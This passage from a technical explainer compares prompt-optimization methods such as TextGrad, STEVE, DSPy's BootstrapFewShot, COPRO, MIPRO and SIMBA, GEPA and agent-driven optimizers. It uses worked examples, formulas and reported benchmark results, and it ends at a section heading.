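
Melcer and colleagues traced one unusually successful Web of Lies prompt back to the criticism behind it. In this run, a critic model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, which served only to improve the critic's prompt.

In the decisive batch, the target model answered "unknown, unknown, unknown" to a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima. The critic declared that all three told the truth and gave the answer a score of 0. This was false, because the status of one of them really was impossible to determine. The error then passed back through the chain:

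1. The criticism of the answers warned that "these logic puzzles are designed to have definitive answers".
2. The criticism of the prompt recommended that it "strongly emphasize" this point.
3. The rewritten prompt told the target model to "avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely".
4. Two rounds later, the prompt read "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and stated that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

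The researchers tested the eight sections of the final prompt separately and found that the one containing this instruction affected accuracy. The instruction worked because "unknown" is seldom the correct answer, and the model was usually wrong when it answered that way. When the loop had the correct answers, the criticisms had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right, so the resulting prompts gave softer advice, such as trying several approaches first. That advice was more accurate, but the model often followed it only partly and gave up early.

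Each step in the chain faithfully passed on the point from the step before, but the accuracy of the criticism did not determine whether the new prompt was better.

### What could still be true of the analogy

The experiment is evidence against the idea that criticism points reliably towards the training answers. It tells us less about tracing an error through a compound system, because each task used a single prompt. In the two-call complaint sorter, the backward pass identified a detail missing from the summary. A one-step rewrite might have found it too, but Melcer and colleagues did not test compound systems. They also used only one model and one set of meta-prompts, and even 30 runs could miss a modest effect.

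Feedback contributed something, because the chained version beat rewriting without training data on two of the three sets. Correct answers may matter more for choosing prompts than for writing them. In an exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic, runs with false training answers did worse when the validation answers were also false (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025).

Validation seems to help mainly by giving the loop more chances to find a good prompt. In a follow-up on Web of Lies with the critic model, generating and testing five candidates per round gave significantly better results than accepting every rewrite. Generating and testing only one did not, even though this would also have rejected harmful changes. These results fit a process of trial and selection better than gradient descent.

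### STEVE and other repairs

Several newer methods keep the written criticism but control when the loop uses it. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two such controls to TextGrad. It generates criticism only from wrong answers, which partly compensates for the missing magnitude, and it rejects rewrites that do too much damage elsewhere, which partly compensates for the missing guarantee.

In one example, an update based on a wrong answer raised a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, but an update based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. After 12 rounds of learning only from mistakes, without further checks, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. It had accumulated rules for difficult cases that interfered with easy ones.

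STEVE therefore tests three candidates per round on two groups of examples. One is a batch of four that the current prompt gets wrong. The other is a sample of 20 from those that the seed prompt got right. Each candidate's score in round $t$ is

$$I - \lambda_t \max(0, R), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

where $I$ is the improvement on the failures and $R$ is the loss of accuracy on the other group. Suppose a candidate fixes two of the four failures but breaks four of the 20 examples. Then $I$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.2. In round 0 the score is 0.2, so the candidate can replace the current prompt. By round 10, $\lambda_t$ has risen to 2.5 and the score is 0, so STEVE rejects the same trade. At the end, a separate validation set determines which of the accepted prompts to keep.

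Xu and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks with three optimizer models, using gpt-3.5-turbo as the target. STEVE beat TextGrad in 29 of the 30 settings and tied in the other, leading by about 7.5 points on average. TextGrad ended below the seed prompt in five settings, while STEVE never did. STEVE also beat REVOLVE, which shows the optimizer model how the answers have changed over earlier rounds, by an average of 3.5 points.

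The size of these gains is uncertain because most test sets had 100 questions or fewer. On a 30-question test about a table of penguins, the seed prompt scored 80.8%, 66.2% and 63.5% in the three settings. The optimizer model plays no part in testing the seed prompt, so these scores should have been about the same.

Tests that removed one control at a time suggest that both help. Accuracy on object counting was 95.7% with both controls, 92.2% with criticism from failures only but no check on other examples, and 87.1% with criticism from all examples. Criticism from correct answers alone gave 76.1%, slightly below the seed prompt's 77.9%, so the drop to 38.5% in the earlier example was not typical.

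The team repeated the comparison with newer models, using gpt-5.4-mini as the target and gpt-5.4 as the optimizer.

| Task | Seed prompt (%) | TextGrad (%) | STEVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder object counting | 18.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Harder geometric shapes | 24.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K-Platinum mathematics | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| DS-1000 programming | 27.5 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

STEVE led TextGrad by about one question out of 1,009 on the mathematics test and about four problems out of 800 on the programming test. The mathematics task left almost no room to improve, but that does not explain the small lead in programming. The checks also add about 72 rollouts to each round.

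## How DSPy's optimizers search over instructions and examples

DSPy is a Python framework for building compound systems without writing their prompts by hand. A programmer declares what each model call takes in and returns, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. While TextGrad passes written criticism back through the system, the DSPy optimizers in this section mostly generate many candidates and choose among them by score. They can rewrite a prompt's instructions and add worked examples.

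Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compared writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand. Their framework replaces this work with three components:

- A signature states the inputs and outputs of one call. The text "question -> answer" is a complete signature, and DSPy turns the field names into a basic instruction.
- A module carries out a signature with a particular technique. The chain-of-thought module, for example, has the model write out its reasoning before the answer.
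- An optimizer takes the program, some training tasks and a metric, and returns a copy of the program with new prompts.

The two-call complaint sorter would need the signatures "complaint -> summary" and "summary -> category", joined by a few lines of ordinary code. If the shop later switches models, it can run the optimizer again instead of rewriting both prompts.

### The credit-assignment problem

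The shop's staff have labelled complaints with categories, but nobody has written reference summaries, so the metric can score only the final category. When the category is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the summary or the sorting caused the error. Working out how much each part contributed to the overall result is called the credit-assignment problem.

As with the cracked kettle, two new prompts may help only in combination. If the new summary prompt asks when any damage appeared and the new sorting prompt covers goods broken on arrival, the scores might look like this:

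| | Seed sorting prompt | New sorting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seed summary prompt | 60% | 60% |
| New summary prompt | 61% | 80% |

Changing one prompt at a time would show almost no benefit from either change, and it is slow because every change needs its own test. Alternatively, the optimizer model can read a history of prompts and scores, as in OPRO, and guess which parts mattered. MIPRO, described below, fits a statistical model to the scores instead.

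### BootstrapFewShot

BootstrapFewShot adds worked examples to each module's prompt and leaves the instructions alone. It collects the examples from successful runs:

1. A teacher program attempts a training task. By default, the teacher is a copy of the program itself.
2. The metric scores the final output.
3. If the output passes, DSPy stores the input and output of every call in the trace as an example for the module that made the call.
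4. DSPy adds up to four of these examples to each module's prompt, then up to twelve ordinary labelled ones.

One correctly sorted complaint gives the summarizer an example of a good summary and the sorter an example of a summary with its category. The shop gets example summaries without its staff writing any.

This procedure assigns credit without any criticism from a model, by assuming that every step was good if the final output was right. That assumption is sometimes false. In one prompt that DSPy built for Llama 2, a worked example includes the statement that shoppers with a 10% discount "will pay 10% of $130 = $13", then gives the correct total of $117. The false statement became part of the prompt because the metric checked only the final number.

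Chance can also determine which examples are kept. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* warns that if a metric gives different scores to the same output, as a judge may, the procedure keeps whichever traces happened to pass. If the program never succeeds, there are no traces to keep, though a stronger model can serve as the teacher. A random-search version builds 16 candidate programs by default, most with different selections of examples, and keeps the one with the highest validation score.

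Khattab and colleagues used this version in their main experiments. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% when the program asked only for an answer. Two rounds of bootstrapping, with the program from the first serving as the teacher in the second, raised this to 61.7%. In the successful traces, the model had written out its working in the space for the answer, and using these traces as examples led it to do the same on new problems. When the program asked for reasoning from the start, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with DSPy's examples, about the same as the 72.4% it scored with examples whose reasoning was written by people.

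Bootstrapped examples also helped a program with two modules, one that writes search queries and one that writes the answer. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two Wikipedia articles, the program scored 31.2% with randomly chosen labelled questions and 39.6% with bootstrapped examples. The labelled questions came without search queries, so only the bootstrapped examples could show the first module what to write.

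### COPRO

COPRO rewrites the instructions without changing the examples. For each module, the optimizer model writes new instructions, ten by default, and DSPy scores each one on the training tasks. In later rounds, the optimizer model reads a list of earlier attempts and proposes more. COPRO returns the program with the best-scoring instructions.

The search is a form of coordinate ascent, which improves one part while holding the others fixed, so it can miss pairs of changes like those in the table above. It also requires many rollouts. With ten proposals, three rounds and two modules, COPRO tests about 60 instructions, which would take 6,000 rollouts on 100 complaints. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tried a similar extension of OPRO but left it out of their main experiments because its results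 did not justify the computation it required.

### How MIPRO proposes prompts

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO to separate writing prompts from credit assignment. MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of worked examples for each module. The optimizer model then writes several instructions for each module, and MIPRO runs a statistical search for the best combination of instructions and examples.

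MIPROv2, the version that DSPy now distributes, gives the optimizer model four kinds of information when it writes an instruction:

- a summary of the training data
- a summary of the program's code and the module's role in it
- bootstrapped examples for the module
- a randomly chosen tip, such as "Don't be afraid to be creative!"

Language models write both summaries. For the data summary in the 2024 experiments, a model read the training tasks in batches, noted patterns, and condensed its notes to two or three sentences. The result could be poor, as when a summary of some flower measurements ended with "Is this correct? Can I improve this? Please let me know if so."

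The optimizer model receives no criticism of failed attempts, and it finishes writing before the search begins. After that, only scores matter.

### How the surrogate chooses combinations

Suppose each of the shop's two modules has three candidate instructions and three sets of examples. That gives nine possible prompts per module and 9 × 9 = 81 combinations. Testing them all on 200 validation complaints would take 16,200 rollouts.

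MIPRO uses a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates which untested combinations are likely to score well. Its surrogate, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then favours choices that are more common in the good group. Suppose the shop has run ten trials and counts the best three as good. The summary instructions might appear in them as follows:

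| Summary instruction | Good trials (3) | Other trials (7) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the complaint in one sentence. | 0 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Summarize the complaint and say when any damage appeared. | 2 | 1 | 2.50 |
| List the customer's main points. | 1 | 3 | 0.83 |

In this simplified version, the ratio is

$$\frac{(g+1)/(3+3)}{(b+1)/(7+3)}$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the counts in the two groups. Adding one to each count stops the search from ruling out an instruction after a few bad trials. The second instruction has the highest ratio, so the next trial will probably use it. The search makes similar comparisons for the sorting instruction and both sets of examples. MIPRO's estimator also considers which choices did well together, which could help it find the useful pair of prompts in the earlier table.

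Each trial uses a small random batch of tasks to save rollouts, with a default of 35 in DSPy's reference for MIPROv2. After every five trials, the program takes the combination with the best average and tests it on the whole validation set. It returns the combination with the highest full score. For the shop, 20 trials would take 700 rollouts and four full tests another 800. That is less than a tenth of the rollouts needed to test every combination fully, but the search would try at most 20 of the 81 combinations.

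The surrogate treats the instructions as labels, without access to their meaning, so it can't use one instruction's results to predict how well a similar one will work. It also can't improve an instruction, so a rule that the optimizer model didn't write won't appear in the final prompt.

A search may cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. For HotPotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues generated 30 instructions and 30 example sets for each of two modules. These allow 810,000 combinations, but the search was limited to about 300 trials.

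### MIPRO's results from 2024

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the optimizers on seven tasks, with Llama-3-8B as the target model and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the optimizer model. The next table gives average test scores over five runs. "Instructions" is MIPRO without examples, and "Examples" is BootstrapFewShot with random search.

| Task | Modules | Seed | Instructions | Examples | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
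| Logic puzzles with negation (ScoNe) | 1 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 2 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with format rules | 2 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Evidence for claims (HoVer) | 4 | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris species | 1 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris species, with a misspelled seed prompt | 1 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

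MIPRO had the highest average score on five tasks, but on ordinary HotPotQA its lead over the next-best method was only 0.2 points and not statistically significant. On the ordinary iris task, it scored higher than random search on the training flowers (98.4% to 95.2%) but lower on the test flowers. This suggests overfitting, although the test set had only 75 flowers and the two methods differed by about four.

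Examples alone beat instructions alone on every task except HotPotQA with format rules. In that task, the correct format depended on the type of answer. A person's name had to be in lower case, for instance, and a date had to end with "Peace!" The seed prompt stated these rules, and a few examples could not illustrate all of them reliably. For heart disease, the seed instruction gave no diagnostic criteria, and the instruction optimizer failed to work any out.

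The experiments give little evidence that the surrogate caused MIPRO's success. When only the examples were optimized, the surrogate scored 46.2% on HotPotQA and 37.6% on HoVer, compared with 45.8% and 37.2% for random search. When only the instructions were optimized, a cruder method, a version of OPRO that credited each module with the whole program's score, reached 39.0% on HotPotQA, ahead of the surrogate's 36.8%, and came within a point of it on HoVer. There is better evidence that optimizing instructions and examples together helps.

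In the OPRO experiments, giving the optimizer model background information raised the HoVer score from 25.7% to 32.5% but lowered the ScoNe score from 76.1% to 73.5%.

### SIMBA

SIMBA, short for Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent, looks for tasks that the program gets right only some of the time. On these tasks, the optimizer model can compare a good trace with a bad one. If the program fails a task every time, its traces may not show what would have worked.

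Suppose six runs on the complaint about the cracked kettle produce four correct answers and two wrong ones. Only the summaries in the successful runs mention that the lid was already cracked when the customer opened the parcel. The optimizer model could turn this difference into the rule "Say when the customer first noticed the damage."

DSPy's source code for SIMBA shows the default procedure:

1. Take 32 training tasks and run each one six times, using programs from a pool that starts with the seed program.
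2. Rank the tasks by the gap between their best and worst scores.
3. Build up to seven new programs from the highest-ranked tasks. Each is a copy of a program in the pool with either a new rule or a successful trace added as an example, chosen at random.
4. Score the new programs on the same 32 tasks and add them all to the pool. Programs with higher scores are more likely to supply later runs and copies.

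After eight rounds, which take up to 3,328 rollouts, SIMBA tests up to seven programs on the full training set. The programs include the seed program and some of the rounds' winners. SIMBA returns the one with the highest score. It has no separate validation set, so that score can overstate performance on new tasks.

SIMBA can write new rules throughout the search, whereas MIPRO must choose from a fixed list. But SIMBA prioritizes tasks with mixed results, so it learns least from tasks the program always fails.

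### Choosing an optimizer

The methods differ in what a language model reads when it writes new text for the prompt, but they all use scores to select the result.

| Optimizer | Changes | What the optimizer model reads | How the program selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Examples | Nothing | Passing score for each trace |
| COPRO | Instructions | Earlier instructions | Training scores |
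| MIPROv2 | Both | Summaries, successful traces and a tip | Surrogate, then validation scores |
| SIMBA | Both | Good and bad traces of the same task | Batch scores, then training scores |

Of the four optimizers, only SIMBA uses a model's analysis of what went wrong. None of them uses feedback text from the metric, such as an explanation of why an answer failed. According to DSPy's selection guide, *Optimizers*, GEPA is the only DSPy optimizer that does.

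The guide recommends BootstrapFewShot to beginners. It suggests COPRO or GEPA when the instructions look wrong but the examples look fine, and MIPROv2 or GEPA when both look weak and the user has room for a longer search. Its suggestions for failures that share a recognizable pattern include SIMBA. It adds that COPRO or MIPROv2 may do better than GEPA for the same cost when the metric doesn't provide detailed feedback.

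Older DSPy guidance bases the choice of optimizer on the amount of data. It recommends BootstrapFewShot for about 10 examples and the random-search version for 50 or more. It recommends MIPROv2 for users who can run 40 or more trials and have at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting. The older guidance estimates that a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, while the newer guide warns that MIPROv2 and GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars.

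These are rules of thumb, and the guide cites no experiments for them. It also says that worked examples tend to overfit and that instructions usually carry over better to new inputs. In the 2024 experiments, examples were more useful than instructions on most of the test sets, but the test questions resembled the training questions, so the results don't show how well either would work on different kinds of input.

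A simpler method may be enough for some tasks. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) tested a control in which the optimizer model writes prompts from randomly chosen examples. On tasks where the main difficulty was formatting the output or following short instructions, this control often performed nearly as well as more elaborate optimizers, at lower cost. GEPA kept an advantage on some open-ended and reasoning tasks. Some prompts also scored much better in validation than on the test set, so comparing validation scores alone could have been misleading.

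## How GEPA rewrites prompts from traces and chooses which to keep

GEPA uses a model to diagnose in writing what went wrong, and it searches over many candidate prompts. TextGrad also has a model criticize what went wrong, but it works on one prompt at a time. MIPRO compares many prompts but writes them all before the search begins, while GEPA writes new ones throughout. GEPA can also build on a prompt that isn't the best overall if it scores highest on at least one example.

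Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced the method for compound systems in *GEPA* (2025) and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. Genetic algorithms improve a population of candidates by changing and recombining them. A Pareto front is the set of options left after removing every option that another matches or beats on every count.

### One round of the search

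GEPA first divides the tasks into a feedback set, whose traces the optimizer model will read, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. It runs the seed program on the whole validation set and records the score on each task separately. Each round then has six steps:

1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool of programs it has kept so far.
2. It picks one of the parent's modules, taking them in turn.
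3. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set, three tasks in the experiments. A feedback function returns a score and some text for each task.
4. The optimizer model reads the module's prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback text, then writes a new prompt for that module.
5. GEPA runs the new program, the child, on the same three tasks. It discards the child unless the average score has improved.
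6. A child that passes joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on the whole validation set.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the program with the highest average validation score.

The test on three tasks saves many rollouts. With 300 validation tasks, a rejected child uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA used 6,871 rollouts and called the optimizer model 64 times. If each call produced one child, about 20 of the 64 children passed, and validation used more than 90% of the rollouts.

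But three tasks make a crude filter. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, and parent and child each have a 50% chance of getting each task right, the child will still beat its parent about 34% of the time. The filter can also block real improvements, because no child can beat a parent that got all three tasks right. A parent with 80% accuracy gets all three right on about half of all batches.

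### What the optimizer model reads

GEPA's feedback function passes the optimizer model any useful text that the metric produces while computing a score. For HotpotQA, the text lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found at each stage. For IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as using a word at least three times, it lists which requirements the answer met and which it missed.

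People can also write the feedback. The shop's staff could add a note to the complaint about the cracked kettle: "This is a delivery problem because the lid was broken when the customer opened the parcel." The optimizer model would then have the shop's rule and would not need to infer it from the label.

Feedback text can supply knowledge that the models lack. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for a new type of AMD processor, and the feedback function used failures such as compiler errors to look up relevant passages in technical manuals. A single prompt found by GEPA raised average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.25% to 26.85%. Without GEPA, letting the coding system search the manuals while it worked gave 16.33%. However, GEPA's prompt was tested on the same tasks used to optimize it, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

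The meta-prompt instructs the optimizer model to collect all "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, because the target model may not have it later, and to include any general strategy that worked. This encourages detailed prompts, which can become too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a terminal agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. The added lines were named lessons for individual tasks. Some details from the first set appeared to be hardcoded, consistent with the finding that the prompt transferred badly.

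### Choosing a parent

Suppose the shop now uses a model to draft replies to complaints, and each reply gets a score between 0 and 1. GEPA has four prompts in its pool and four validation tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Tasks led | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2 | 1/2 |
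| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1/4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

D has the second-best mean, but GEPA won't use it as a parent because it doesn't have the top score on any task. B beats D on all four, so D probably has little to add. C has the worst mean but scores 0.9 on task 3, where no other prompt exceeds 0.6. C may contain a useful rule, perhaps about refunds, and a rewrite could keep that rule while correcting C's other weaknesses. A search that always started from B would find the rule only if the optimizer model happened to write it again.

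Suppose a prompt E matches B's 0.8 on task 2 but does worse than B on the other tasks. E's tie for the lead on task 2 would give it a one-in-five chance of selection. GEPA excludes E before choosing because B is at least as good on every task. Excluded prompts stay in the pool, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes, but they can't become parents later because the best score on each task can only rise.

The rule is less selective when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Every prompt that solves a task then shares the lead on it, and all prompts share the lead on a task that none of them solves. If two prompts on the front solve 180 and 150 of 300 tasks, GEPA is at most 1.2 times as likely to choose the better one as the other. A prompt can also reach the front through a lucky answer, so GEPA may use rollouts on a prompt with no real advantage.

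*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a short run on a set of mathematics problems. The one-line seed prompt scored 85.9% in validation. The first rewrite required the final answer in a box, with exact values instead of decimals, and scored 86.75%. A rewrite of that prompt added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about the subject, and scored 91.85%. The next two proposals failed the small test. The last one passed but scored 91.2%, slightly below the best prompt. GEPA still kept it as a possible parent because it did better on some problems.

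### Merging two lines of rewrites

GEPA changes one module at a time, so different lines of descent may improve different modules. An optional merge step combines these improvements. It looks for two programs on the front that share an ancestor, where neither program descends from the other or scores below that ancestor. At least one module must have changed in only one of the two lines.

If one line of the two-call complaint sorter had a better summary prompt and the other had a better sorting prompt, the merged program would take both. If both lines had changed the same module, the merged program would take the version from the higher-scoring program. No model writes anything in this step. In *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026), a later variant, a merged program must do at least as well as its stronger parent on a sample of validation tasks before it gets a full evaluation.

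The conditions are strict, so merges are rare. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five per run.

### A search prompt before and after

The HotpotQA system searches Wikipedia twice. After the first search, one module summarizes the results and another writes a query for the second search. The seed prompt for the query-writing module was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It included no explanation of what the query was for.

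GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini ran to several hundred words. Its main points were:

| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find documents that the first search missed and the answer requires. |
| Common pattern | The first search often covers only one part of the question. The missing documents often concern something broader that the summary mentions. |
| Mistake to avoid | Do not rephrase the question or repeat facts from the summary. |
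| Example about places | If the summary gives a small parish's population but the question is about the region, search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". |
| Example about music | If the summary describes a song but the question asks for its album, search for the album. |

The optimizer model could find the common pattern because the feedback text named the missing documents. The Madeira query probably comes from a training question, so the prompt mixes a general rule with a detail from the training data. MIPROv2's prompt for the same module contained instructions to reason step by step and write a query for additional evidence, followed by worked examples, but it did not describe which documents were usually missing.

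Large gains can come early. On PUPA, a task in which a model must remove private details from a request before passing it to an outside model, one rewrite raised the score from 82.3 to 91.0. The next two rewrites, each built on the last, raised it to 94.4 and then 94.7, while the prompts kept getting longer.

### Scores against other prompt optimizers

Agrawal and colleagues gave each prompt optimizer about the same number of rollouts. The table shows test scores for GPT-4.1 Mini. For the last column, GEPA wrote and tested the prompts using Qwen3 8B, and GPT-4.1 Mini then ran them unchanged.

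| Task | Seed | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA prompts from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 | 62.33 | 69.00 | 65.67 | 65.67 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.15 | 48.64 | 52.72 | 55.95 | 49.83 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 48.33 | 47.67 | 51.67 | 56.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 83.37 | 85.68 | 94.47 | 96.46 | 90.05 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 49.33 | 51.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 | 59.33 | 52.67 |
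| LiveBench mathematics | 58.20 | 61.84 | 63.84 | 64.13 | 64.13 | 59.31 |
| Average gain | | +5.64 | +6.11 | +12.19 | +13.33 | +9.00 |

GEPA's average gain was about twice that of MIPROv2 or TextGrad, but more than 40% of that gain came from HotpotQA. TextGrad came within 0.3 points of GEPA on LiveBench, and a version of MIPROv2 without worked examples came within 0.7 points on IFBench and 0.4 on HoVer. The ten-point gain on AIME is less certain than its size suggests, because the test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted five times each.

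GEPA received feedback for each module, but the software that ran TextGrad did not support this, and MIPROv2 does not use feedback text. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of GEPA's algorithm and its extra feedback.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 9.62 points, while MIPROv2 raised it by 2.61. GEPA also beat GRPO's average with far fewer rollouts. Worked examples had usually helped more than instructions in the 2024 MIPRO experiments, but GEPA outperformed MIPROv2 using only instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this change partly to newer models being better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes them cheaper to use.

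The prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B did better on GPT-4.1 Mini than those MIPROv2 and TextGrad developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The benefit was largest on HotpotQA, where a prompt can explain how the search system works, and only 3.3 points on AIME and 1.1 on LiveBench. This suggests that facts about a task transfer more easily between models than advice on how to reason, though six tasks are too few to confirm this.

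### Tests of selection and merging

To test the selection rule, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA chose parent prompts. One version always rewrote the prompt with the best average score. Another used beam search with the best four prompts. All the scores below are for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Seed | Best average | Beam search | GEPA's rule | GEPA's rule with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
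| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| Average gain | | +6.05 | +5.11 | +12.44 | +8.78 |

GEPA's rule scored highest of the three selection methods on every task. The version that always rewrote the highest-scoring prompt tended to find one improvement and then use its remaining rollouts trying to refine it, without success. GEPA's individual leads are modest for test sets of 221 to 300 examples, and the scores have no measure of variation between runs, but its rule led on all four tasks.

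MIPROv2 gained 6.26 points on the same four tasks. With this model, GEPA therefore did no better than MIPROv2 when it only read traces and rewrote the best prompt. It did better only when it also used the per-task selection rule. The experiment doesn't measure how much the traces contributed, because every version of GEPA read them.

Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini on average but hurt Qwen3 8B. On IFBench, it reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 38.61 to 28.23, well below the seed prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to using the same merge settings for both models, and suggest that GEPA should wait to merge until the lines of descent differ enough. IFBench itself may also be part of the problem, because it tests kinds of requirements that do not appear in the training or validation tasks, so a good validation score may be a poor guide. The version that always rewrote the best prompt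 also scored below the seed prompt on IFBench, without any merging.

### Agents that read all the traces

GEPA's optimizer model reads only a few traces at a time, chosen by fixed rules. Several projects from 2026 instead use an agent that can open files and run code. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a coding agent to improve a harness, the code that surrounds a model and controls what it receives. The agent can inspect the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. The system keeps a Pareto front but has no rule for choosing a parent.

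Singh and colleagues' single-pass method removes the search altogether and lets the coding agent choose how to analyse the traces. In 24 recorded runs, the agent typically calculated statistics, such as success rates by type of task, and then read the episodes that looked most informative. Of its 816 tool calls, 184 computed statistics and 510 inspected individual episodes.

Some problems are easier to find this way. In one set of traces, the target model called the same lookup tool 284 times, and 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. In the telecom task, some customers needed to pay a bill before their service could return, but the target model didn't use the payment tool in any of the 50 episodes. The coding agent noticed the omission and wrote a rule for it, while GEPA's prompt had no such rule. Feedback text that named the missing step might have helped GEPA find it too.

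Singh and colleagues also argue that small batches can't reliably reveal an error that occurs in 16 of 50 episodes. This example is weaker because a random batch of three would include at least one such episode about 69% of the time. GEPA's optimizer model would often receive an example of the error, but it would have no way to determine how common the error was.

In both methods, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the prompts for GPT-5.4-mini, which ran with its reasoning turned off. When both methods had only the same pool of tasks, the single pass gained 16.6 points on average and GEPA gained 10.9. The single pass scored 83.3% on simulated household tasks, compared with 74.0% for GEPA, but GEPA did better on spreadsheet tasks, with 60.7% against 51.3%. Each pass cost about $1.60, not counting the cost of producing the traces, while GEPA cost between $0.74 and $4.50 per task.

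GEPA could do very little searching in this comparison. Singh and colleagues gave it 120 rollouts per run, compared with 1,839 to 7,051 in the original Qwen3 8B experiments. With a pool of 50 tasks and batches of three, scoring the seed prompt and accepting one rewrite would use 106 of those 120 rollouts. But more rollouts might not have helped on the telecom task, because GEPA returned an identical prompt when they doubled the limit.

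In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the search but let an agent run it. Their system, ReASearch, gives the agent tools for drawing training tasks, testing a prompt on chosen examples, measuring validation accuracy and analysing results in Python. The agent decides which tool to use next and when to return to an earlier prompt. It also keeps a file of lessons for when its earlier conversation no longer fits in its context.

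In one run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, a prompt scored 63.6% in validation. The agent then made three changes at once, and the score fell by three points. It traced the fall to a search command that missed some files, restored the earlier prompt, and added back a single sentence about formatting. The new version scored 71.2%.

Li and colleagues compared ReASearch with GEPA over three runs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimizer and the same number of calls to the target model.

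| Task | Seed | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.00 | 50.67 | 52.00 |
| GSM8K | 81.20 | 82.11 | 83.40 |
| HotpotQA | 63.00 | 65.80 | 67.60 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.56 | 42.22 | 53.33 |

ReASearch led by less than two points on three tasks and by 11 on Terminal-Bench, where the traces are long and the agent has more to analyse. Without its memory, it scored 48.15% on Terminal-Bench and 49.33% on AIME, where GEPA scored higher. Removing the Python tool had a smaller effect. The agent could see only the overall validation score, because AIME accuracy fell from 52% to about 50% when it could also read the validation traces.

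The final prompt doesn't have to be the one with the best validation score. In an AIME run, the agent combined earlier prompts into a new one and submitted it without validating it. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the test, while the best validated prompt scored 49.3%. The difference was four answers out of 150, so it is weak evidence for trusting the agent's judgement over validation scores.

GEPA improved GPT-4.1 Mini much less in these experiments than in the original ones. Scores rose by 4.7 points instead of 10 on AIME, and by 2.8 instead of 31 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA systems differed, because Li and colleagues gave the model the relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones. The model therefore had no search queries to write, and the lessons that had helped most in the original system no longer applied.

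## What the gains consist of and whether they carry over to new inputs

A much simpler way of writing prompts might produce part of the reported gains if it also tried several prompts and kept the best. The selected prompt's validation score may also be partly luck, which will not help on new tasks.

### A control that only proposes and selects

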